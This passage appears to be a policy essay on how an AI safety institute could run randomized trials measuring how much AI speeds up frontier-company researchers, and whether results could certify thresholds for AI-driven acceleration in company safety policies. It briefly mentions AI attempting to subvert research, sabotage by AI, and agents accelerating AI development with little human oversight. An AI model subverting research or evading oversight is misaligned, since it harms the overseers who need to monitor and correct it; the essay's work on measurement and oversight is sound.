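At a frontier company, this gap could be large. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, according to Brinsa. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but someone who believes that figure would expect to spend a full day without AI on what normally takes 40 minutes, and may well decline to work without it.

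Payment would do less to persuade the company's researchers than it did to persuade METR's developers. At the $150 an hour that Becker and colleagues first paid, a researcher would earn $7,200 for 48 hours of sessions. That is less than the company spends in two working days on a researcher who costs it $1 million a year.

An institute could instead offer anyone who refuses the full trial a version without the no-AI session. This would at least measure how much more the newest model helps them than the older one does. The company could also give the institute anonymous records of how much everyone uses AI. If the people who refused used it much more than those who joined, the institute's estimate would probably be too low.

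In the team test, by contrast, nobody can easily opt out of the tools their team has. But companies often release software to some teams before others, and nobody would lose a tool they already had. An ethics board might reasonably accept the test if the institute looked only at the output of whole teams.

### Keeping secrets without losing time

Some of the best tasks for a trial would come from the work that companies guard most closely, such as finding out why a large training run failed. The institute's staff could work on the company's premises, using its equipment, and leave the raw data there. They could then publish the trial plan, the speedup factor and its uncertainty interval. A trial might need fewer redactions than METR's assessment did, because that assessment relied on evidence about how Anthropic makes progress, which would help a rival much more than researchers' average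 time across 40 tasks.

Grading is more awkward because people who can judge a frontier research task well often work for a rival, used to work for the company or hope to work there. METR disclosed that, during its assessment, one team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors also cover conflicts of interest and include "cool off" periods. An institute could have academics grade the less secret tasks and the company's own experts grade the rest without knowing who had used which AI.

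IFP considers worries about commercial secrecy manageable overall. It argues that the leading companies in the US and China probably know most of the general technical facts already, and that the most sensitive details could go to the US government alone. The second point is less helpful to AISI, because it is a foreign body to most frontier companies. AISI may find Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, easier to work with.

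A company might also fear that rivals would catch up while its researchers were busy with the trial. The estimate of 720 working days suggests this is a weak objection for a large company, but a random draw could still pick someone who is needed to keep a training run going that week. Participants could be allowed to move a session to another day if they weren't told which AI, if any, they would have until the session began, so that they couldn't selectively put off the sessions without AI. If several companies took part at once, none would fall far behind the others, though companies outside the agreement would still gain a little.

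### Reasons to look slow, or fast

Companies also have an interest in the result. A company has a reason to show a low speedup if a high one would trigger extra precautions or slow down research, and a reason to show a high one if it is trying to raise money.

Anthropic's August risk report shows how much can depend on a small difference in the estimated speedup. The public version put the speedup below the company's threshold of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the company had passed 2 overall. METR, which read the private version, calculated from its figures that one of the main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

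METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic decided how to word this borderline result for the public, and its wording put the company on the safer side of the threshold. None of this is evidence of bad faith, and Anthropic did let METR read the private version of the report.

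Even a single trial can create conflicting incentives. Chan and colleagues note that if people working with AI did far better than AI alone, the result could undermine a company's marketing of its agents. If AI alone did better, the public might worry about unemployment or about losing control of AI.

A company that wanted a low figure could offer tasks that people do quickly by hand, or provide the newest model without the tools that make it useful. Participants could also distort the result without the company's involvement. If the true speedup is 2 and they take 20% longer than necessary in the sessions with AI, the trial measures 1.67. If they take 20% longer in the sessions without AI instead, it measures 2.4.

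An institute can block some of this by drawing the researchers' names and the tasks itself, and by checking that the tools match those the researchers use on ordinary days. A bonus for every good answer that arrives early would discourage dawdling in all conditions, though it would be small compared with what a researcher might gain from the company's shares. The system's records would also make it easy to notice someone who normally sends an agent dozens of instructions a day but sends only three during a session.

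### Who should run it?

An institute could run the trial itself, hire a contractor to run it, or check the results of a trial the company runs. Each arrangement has a partial precedent.

| | Run by the institute | Run by a contractor | Run by the company and audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest precedent | AISI's workplace pilot | RAND's cyber trial for AISI | Anthropic's February staff survey, which METR reviewed |
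| Who assigns the AI | Institute | Contractor, under the institute's plan | Company |
| Main advantage | The company can't choose a favourable design | Experienced staff, who don't have to be civil servants | Secrets stay in the company, and it knows its own tools |
| Main weakness | Needs rare staff and deep access | The contractor may want to stay on good terms with the company | The auditor may find mistakes too late to correct them |

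An audit is the easiest option to arrange, but it can come too late. When METR (2026) reviewed the February survey, it could criticise the questions but could not ask the staff better ones afterwards. An auditor of a trial would need to approve the plan beforehand and watch the random draw. Even then, the company would be producing the evidence the government uses to decide how to treat it.

A contractor brings skills that an institute may lack, and could report to the institute instead of the company. But few organisations can do this work, and they depend on frontier companies for access. METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A contractor in the same position might hesitate to report that a company had interfered with a trial. An institute with legal rights of access would have less reason to hesitate, but neither AISI nor CAISI can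 currently count on such rights.

Chan and colleagues at GovAI leave trials to the companies, which would use them to find out whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as research that makes models more capable. Governments would build the confidential reporting systems and might publish only industry-wide totals. The reports would cover how computing power is divided, what share of research spending goes to computing power, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and any attempts by AI to subvert research. Nonprofits and other outsiders would make estimates from public sources and design surveys and time-tracking software.

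This division makes sense for routine monitoring, since a company can run trials more often than a government could and needs the results for its own decisions. It is less suitable once a result can trigger restrictions, because the company would be assessing itself.

Splitting the work between the company and the institute seems best. The company would provide the models, accounts, workspace and automatic records. The institute would write the plan, invite the participants, choose the tasks and decide at random who uses which AI. A contractor paid by the institute could manage the sessions and hire the graders.

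The institute could run a small pilot first. Twenty volunteers could each do two tasks with the newest model and two with last year's, so nobody would have to work without AI. This would take at most 80 working days in total, plus practice and preparation. If task times varied as much as they did in METR's early-2025 trial, the pilot would have an 80% chance of detecting a speedup of about 1.5 times over last year's model. It would also show whether the company would let the institute publish the result.

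## Would the result support a certification?

A good trial could support a certificate that AI speeds up a company's researchers by at least a stated amount. It would give weaker support for certifying that the speedup is below a given level, because the researchers whom AI helps most are the most likely to refuse to take part. The trial alone also couldn't establish that AI progress had doubled, which is one of the two ways to cross Anthropic's threshold.

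### The companies' thresholds

An institute that wanted to issue a certificate could adopt a threshold from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which have each written thresholds for AI research automation into their safety policies.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 gives two ways to cross its threshold. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or overall AI capabilities could improve at "double the rate of progress", plausibly in large part because of automation. Doubling means making two years' worth of normal progress in one year. If more computing power and better algorithms normally combine to give a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

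Anthropic warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity. An earlier version of the definition described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take that phrase to mean either one, so Anthropic (2026) clarified the definition in April.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". It reaches the Critical level if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. These definitions may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face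 breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines an acceleration level, reached when the use of AI has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google gives no number for "substantially" and no dates for "historical". The framework also defines an automation level, reached when AI can do all the work of any Google team that is improving AI capabilities, for about the same cost.

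| Threshold | What it concerns | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacing research staff | A model's ability | Anthropic's whole research staff |
| Anthropic, doubled progress | Rate of progress | The rate Anthropic would expect, and the fastest extended rate it has seen, without significant help from AI |
| OpenAI, High | Staff productivity | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical (research agent) | A model's ability | None stated |
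| OpenAI, Critical (faster generations) | Rate of progress | 2024 |
| Google, acceleration | Rate of progress | "Historical rates" |
| Google, automation | A model's ability | Any Google team working on AI capabilities |

Only OpenAI's High level closely resembles what an uplift trial measures. An institute could test it fairly directly by checking whether researchers with today's AI get as much done as researchers given the AI tools of 2024 and a human engineer as an assistant. Testing thresholds about a model's ability requires sessions in which AI works alone, and testing thresholds about the rate of progress requires evidence from outside the trial.

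Each company currently judges for itself whether it has crossed a red line for AI self-improvement. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity, including CAISI for both, but none for self-improvement. The post calls for independent bodies to make the judgment instead. They would have to act quickly, because if progress were five times as fast as in 2024, waiting four months to confirm that the acceleration was lasting would allow 20 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace.

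### The argument, premise by premise

The case for issuing a certificate on the strength of a trial has four premises:

1. The trial measures its participants' speedup without bias.
2. The participants stand for the company.
3. Staff speedup tracks the quantity in the threshold.
4. The result still holds when the institute issues the certificate.

Random assignment makes the first premise the easiest to defend. Participants can still dawdle, withhold tasks or secretly use AI, but set tasks and automatic records would prevent or expose much of this. It is harder to match the control group to the threshold's baseline. A control group using last year's model is the wrong comparison for a threshold that refers to 2024. A control group without AI is closer to Anthropic's baseline, but its members may have become slower at working without it. OpenAI could bring back its 2024 models for a few sessions,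 but researchers' habits would still differ from those they had in 2024. So the premise can hold if it means "faster than without AI today", but only roughly if it means "faster than in 2024".

The second premise fails if many of the invited researchers refuse. Even if they all take part, an average over all researchers may be the wrong figure. A few people may make most of a company's progress, and AI could help them much more or much less than it helps everyone else. The institute could invite a larger share of the staff on the most important projects and report their speedup separately, but with only ten or so such people, the interval around that estimate would be wide.

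The third premise is the weakest. By Ryan Greenblatt's estimates, researchers would have to be about five times as fast before AI progress doubled, and the conversion Anthropic used in April implies about 40 times. A certificate that staff are twice as fast would therefore be weak evidence of whether progress has doubled.

The best reply is to write a new threshold that a trial can measure. Anthropic accepts that adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with lighter precautions, may make sense. IFP thinks concrete thresholds could also help opposing camps compromise, since some of them disagree mainly about how much acceleration is possible. A camp that doesn't expect much acceleration gives up little by agreeing to act if a large one occurs.

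However, nobody has shown how large a staff speedup comes before a dangerous acceleration, so the new threshold would be partly arbitrary. It could also miss the most worrying case. If a company ran thousands of agents on research that no person directed, progress could accelerate while each researcher's own tasks went only twice as fast.

As for the fourth premise, a certificate can go out of date quickly. If the speedup grows by 5% a month, a company at 1.7 passes 2 in a little over three months. RAND took about eight months to publish its cyber trial. An institute could prepare the tasks in advance and report within weeks, but the company could still start using a better model the day after the last session. A finding that the company has crossed the threshold should last longer, because researchers rarely have to go back to worse tools.

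### What a result of 2.4 would support

Suppose a trial finds that researchers are 2.4 times as fast with AI, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 3.6, and the threshold is a staff speedup of 2. The estimate is above the threshold, but the institute can't certify the speedup as either above or below 2, because the data are compatible with true values on both sides, such as 1.7 and 3.5.

On the log scale, the estimated speedup of 2.4 is less than one standard error above the threshold of 2. The difference is ln 2.4 − ln 2, or about 0.18, and the standard error is (ln 3.6 − ln 1.6) / 3.92, or about 0.21. If the true speedup were exactly 2, chance alone would produce a result of 2.4 or higher about 19% of the time. If the institute had no other evidence and the trial had no bias, the probability that the speedup exceeds 2 would be about 81%. This is useful evidence, but it falls well short of the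 usual standard for a scientific finding.

The trial would have to be about five times as large for the same estimate to have an interval with its lower end at the threshold of 2. The 80-person design outlined earlier would be roughly that precise. Even with that design, the interval around any estimate between about 1.7 and 2.4 would include the threshold. An institute therefore needs a third verdict, "undetermined", and would probably have to use it often for a company whose speedup is near 2.

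If the threshold is doubled progress instead of doubled staff speed, uncertainty about how much labour matters to progress adds to the uncertainty in the trial's result. The table applies the simple model of labour and compute to the bottom, middle and top of the interval, with compute held fixed.

| Weight on labour | Progress if the speedup is 1.6 | If 2.4 | If 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
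| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.7 | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |

Progress reaches double only in the bottom right corner. So the same trial leans towards "above 2" for staff speed and "not crossed" for Anthropic's threshold. An institute that didn't say which quantity it meant could mislead readers even if its numbers were accurate.

### Why a high result is easier to trust

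Refusals and withheld tasks push the measured speedup down. If a trial with these problems still finds a high speedup, the true one is probably higher. If it finds a low speedup, the institute can't tell whether AI helps little or these problems hid the benefit.

In the earlier example of refusals, 60 of 100 invited researchers accept, and AI makes them 1.8 times as fast. At one extreme, AI doesn't speed up the other 40 at all, and the average for all 100 is still about 1.4 (calculated on the log scale). At the other, it makes them 12 times as fast, the figure that Anthropic's staff gave in informal polls in October, and the average is about 3.8. Leaving aside chance variation, the institute could defend "at least 1.4" to almost anyone, but not "below 2", even though the trial measured 1.8.

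This asymmetry depends on the other errors being small, but faded skills, dawdling in the sessions without AI, and short, well-defined tasks could all make the speedup look too high. An institute can claim "at least this much" only after checking for these errors, and should limit the claim to the kind of work it tested.

If the threshold is doubled progress, a staff speedup of 3 doesn't establish that it has been crossed, because compute and other bottlenecks usually make the gain in progress smaller than the gain in staff speed. A sound finding that staff are only 1.2 times as fast would be real evidence that it hasn't been crossed, but not proof, because agents might be doing research without any person's involvement. An all-clear would still need separate evidence about what the agents were doing.

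### False alarms and missed crossings

How sure the institute has to be depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A false alarm is a serious mistake if it stops work. At its Critical level, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Crossing Anthropic's threshold has milder automatic consequences, such as outside review of any risk report with significant redactions. Lesser precautions also take resources. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds a computing overhead of about 20%. IFP adds that slowing frontier AI development could delay benefits such as new treatments for disease.

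Failing to detect that a model has crossed the threshold could be worse than a false alarm, and harder to reverse. Anthropic expects that a sharp acceleration of AI research could make the other dangers in its policy, including biological weapons and sabotage by AI, develop very quickly. Google warns that the theft of models that have reached its acceleration threshold could leave society less able to adapt to powerful AI. By the time a later trial revealed the mistake, the company might have trained several more generations of models with too little security.

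Decision theory gives a simple rule for weighing the two. Precautions are worth taking if

probability of a crossing > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed crossing)

If a missed crossing would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the institute should call for precautions once the probability of a crossing passes 10%. If a false alarm would do nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90%. The trial that found 2.4 gave a probability of 81%, which would justify precautions in the first case but not in the second. It would make sense to ask for less disruptive steps, such as tighter security and a confidential warning to the government, on weak evidence, and to require much stronger evidence before halting development.

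The choice of who bears the burden of proof has a similar effect. A result of 2.4 with an interval from 1.6 to 3.6 triggers the precautions if the company has to prove that it hasn't crossed the threshold, but not if the government has to prove that it has. A company that is presumed to be below the threshold benefits from a small trial that is too noisy to show otherwise, while one that has to prove it is below has a reason to supply enough researchers for a precise trial.

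OpenAI has already put the burden on itself in cybersecurity. After testing its Astra model, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". It then gathered more evidence, and on September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model met the Critical threshold. An institute could use the same two steps for research automation. A formal verdict of "cannot rule out" would lead to temporary precautions and a larger trial.

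The drawback is that companies may soon be unable to rule anything out. In February 2026, Anthropic said that confidently ruling out an earlier research threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In its risk report that month, Anthropic also said it hoped to develop new assessment methods as models outgrew the existing ones. If "cannot rule out" applied to every new model, it would no longer help anyone decide which models needed extra precautions.

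### Measuring progress directly

An institute might avoid the difficulty of inferring progress from staff speed by measuring progress directly. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a way to do this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argued that companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, its perplexity over the two is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. Pretraining loss is the loss after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a huge amount of text.

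Pachocki also published OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on the company's internal code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The second line covers less than a year, so its slope could change a lot as OpenAI adds models.

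Pretraining loss has practical advantages over a trial. Nobody has to work without AI, and the company can repeat the test for every model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also notes that pretraining loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A government institute could measure the loss on its own secret collection of text, but it would need access to models straight after pretraining, and companies don't normally release them at that stage.

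But a sevenfold change in the fall of loss doesn't mean a sevenfold change in AI progress. In a METR research note of December 5, summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's loss breaks from its earlier trend but two broader indexes of capability do not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which a test of single predictions doesn't measure. Whatever the reason, an institute that used loss to certify the rate of progress could find that OpenAI had passed Anthropic's "double" several times over, while one that used the indexes might find no change.

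Anthropic's chief science officer raises other objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). As Kaplan describes OpenAI's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

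One is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from feedback on the results. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which scored 127 and 149 for capability, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have treated the two models the same, because their pretraining loss was roughly equal.

A limit on loss would also encourage companies to get more of their progress from reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. A company waiting at the limit could spend the time finding better training methods, then move ahead quickly once the limit rose. A company might also game the measure by training its models on text that resembled the test, although a secret government test would make this harder. These objections are strong if loss is the only limit, but weaker if it is one measure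 among several. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports using it as one of several measures.

### Faster progress can have other causes

Even a perfect measure of progress wouldn't show whether AI was responsible for it. In the simple model with equal weights on labour and compute, a company that triples its computing power and has 1.5 times as many researchers progresses 2.1 times as fast (√(3 × 1.5)) without any help from AI.

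OpenAI's falling loss has a plausible explanation of this kind. The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described its model of around March 2026, known as Spud, as combining the results of two years of research. If the company fixed its pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research and used computing power it had previously been unable to use, loss would drop sharply for a while. gw is not certain that this happened, but prefers this explanation unless someone offers a better one. If it is right, the fast decline should slow once OpenAI has caught up, so the next few models will help to test it.

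Something similar happened in 2024, when frontier models began improving nearly twice as fast by Epoch AI's index. In an online comment, Popst argues from anecdotal evidence that this came at least 18 months before AI was speeding up researchers' coding. Epoch AI found that the acceleration coincided with several changes in how companies built and ran models, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. One of Epoch's four measures showed no acceleration, possibly because models get only five attempts and no outside tools on it.

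A test based only on the rate of progress would therefore have come close to a false alarm in 2024, when progress nearly doubled. Anthropic's threshold guards against this in two ways. Its baseline includes the fastest extended progress the company saw without significant help from AI, so an acceleration like that of 2024 raises the baseline if it lasts for at least three generations of models. The policy also requires that automation, rather than extra staff, computing power or general productivity, could plausibly explain much of the doubling. "Plausibly" is a low standard of proof, which makes it easier to find that the threshold has been crossed.

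A randomized trial can isolate what AI contributes, which loss curves and capability indexes can't. Suppose the pace of progress has doubled and a trial finds that AI makes staff 1.5 times as fast. Under the simple model with equal weights, that speedup accounts for a factor of about 1.2, or about 30% of the acceleration on a log scale, so something else must explain most of it. A staff speedup of 4 could account for the whole doubling. The calculation leaves out agents working alone and depends heavily on the assumed weights.

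Whether the cause of rapid progress matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. A government worried that defenders won't have time to prepare for new models should respond to rapid progress whatever its cause, and could use a limit like the one Pachocki proposed. But a government worried that AI will keep accelerating its own development while people oversee less of it needs to know the cause.

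### A finding an institute could defend

With the result in the example, an institute could reasonably publish something like this:

> In March 2027, access to models A and B made participating researchers 2.4 times as fast as they were without AI on research tasks lasting up to a day. The 95% interval is 1.6 to 3.6. Sixty of the 100 researchers invited took part. We cannot determine whether the speedup exceeds 2, and this result does not establish how fast AI is improving. The finding expires on June 30 or when researchers begin using a more capable model, whichever comes first.

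Giving a range instead of a pass or a fail lets readers apply their own threshold. Naming the models matters because researchers may be using systems the public has never seen. The refusal rate lets readers judge how far to trust a low figure.

A certificate's dates could follow the pattern of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic publishes a new report every three to six months, describing its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. A certificate could have a similar trigger, so that such a model would end an all-clear before its expiry date.

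The trial can help set that date. If the newest model makes researchers 1.5 times as fast as last year's model does, the speedup has been growing by about 3.4% a month. At that rate, an upper limit of 1.6 would stay below 2 for six or seven months. At 10% a month, it would reach 2 in less than two and a half months, so an institute that is unsure of the growth rate should choose the shorter period.

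Alongside the speedup, the institute should publish, or at least examine, the company's trends in loss and capability, the growth of its staff and computing power, and the results of AI working alone. If the trial finds a small speedup but capabilities are suddenly improving twice as fast, the institute should not give an all-clear until someone can explain the difference.

Safety engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats safety cases as a goal, while acknowledging that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in other industries. In a safety case for research automation, a company would have to defend each of the four premises separately, and the institute could reject the argument over a single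 weak premise, even if the trial had gone perfectly.
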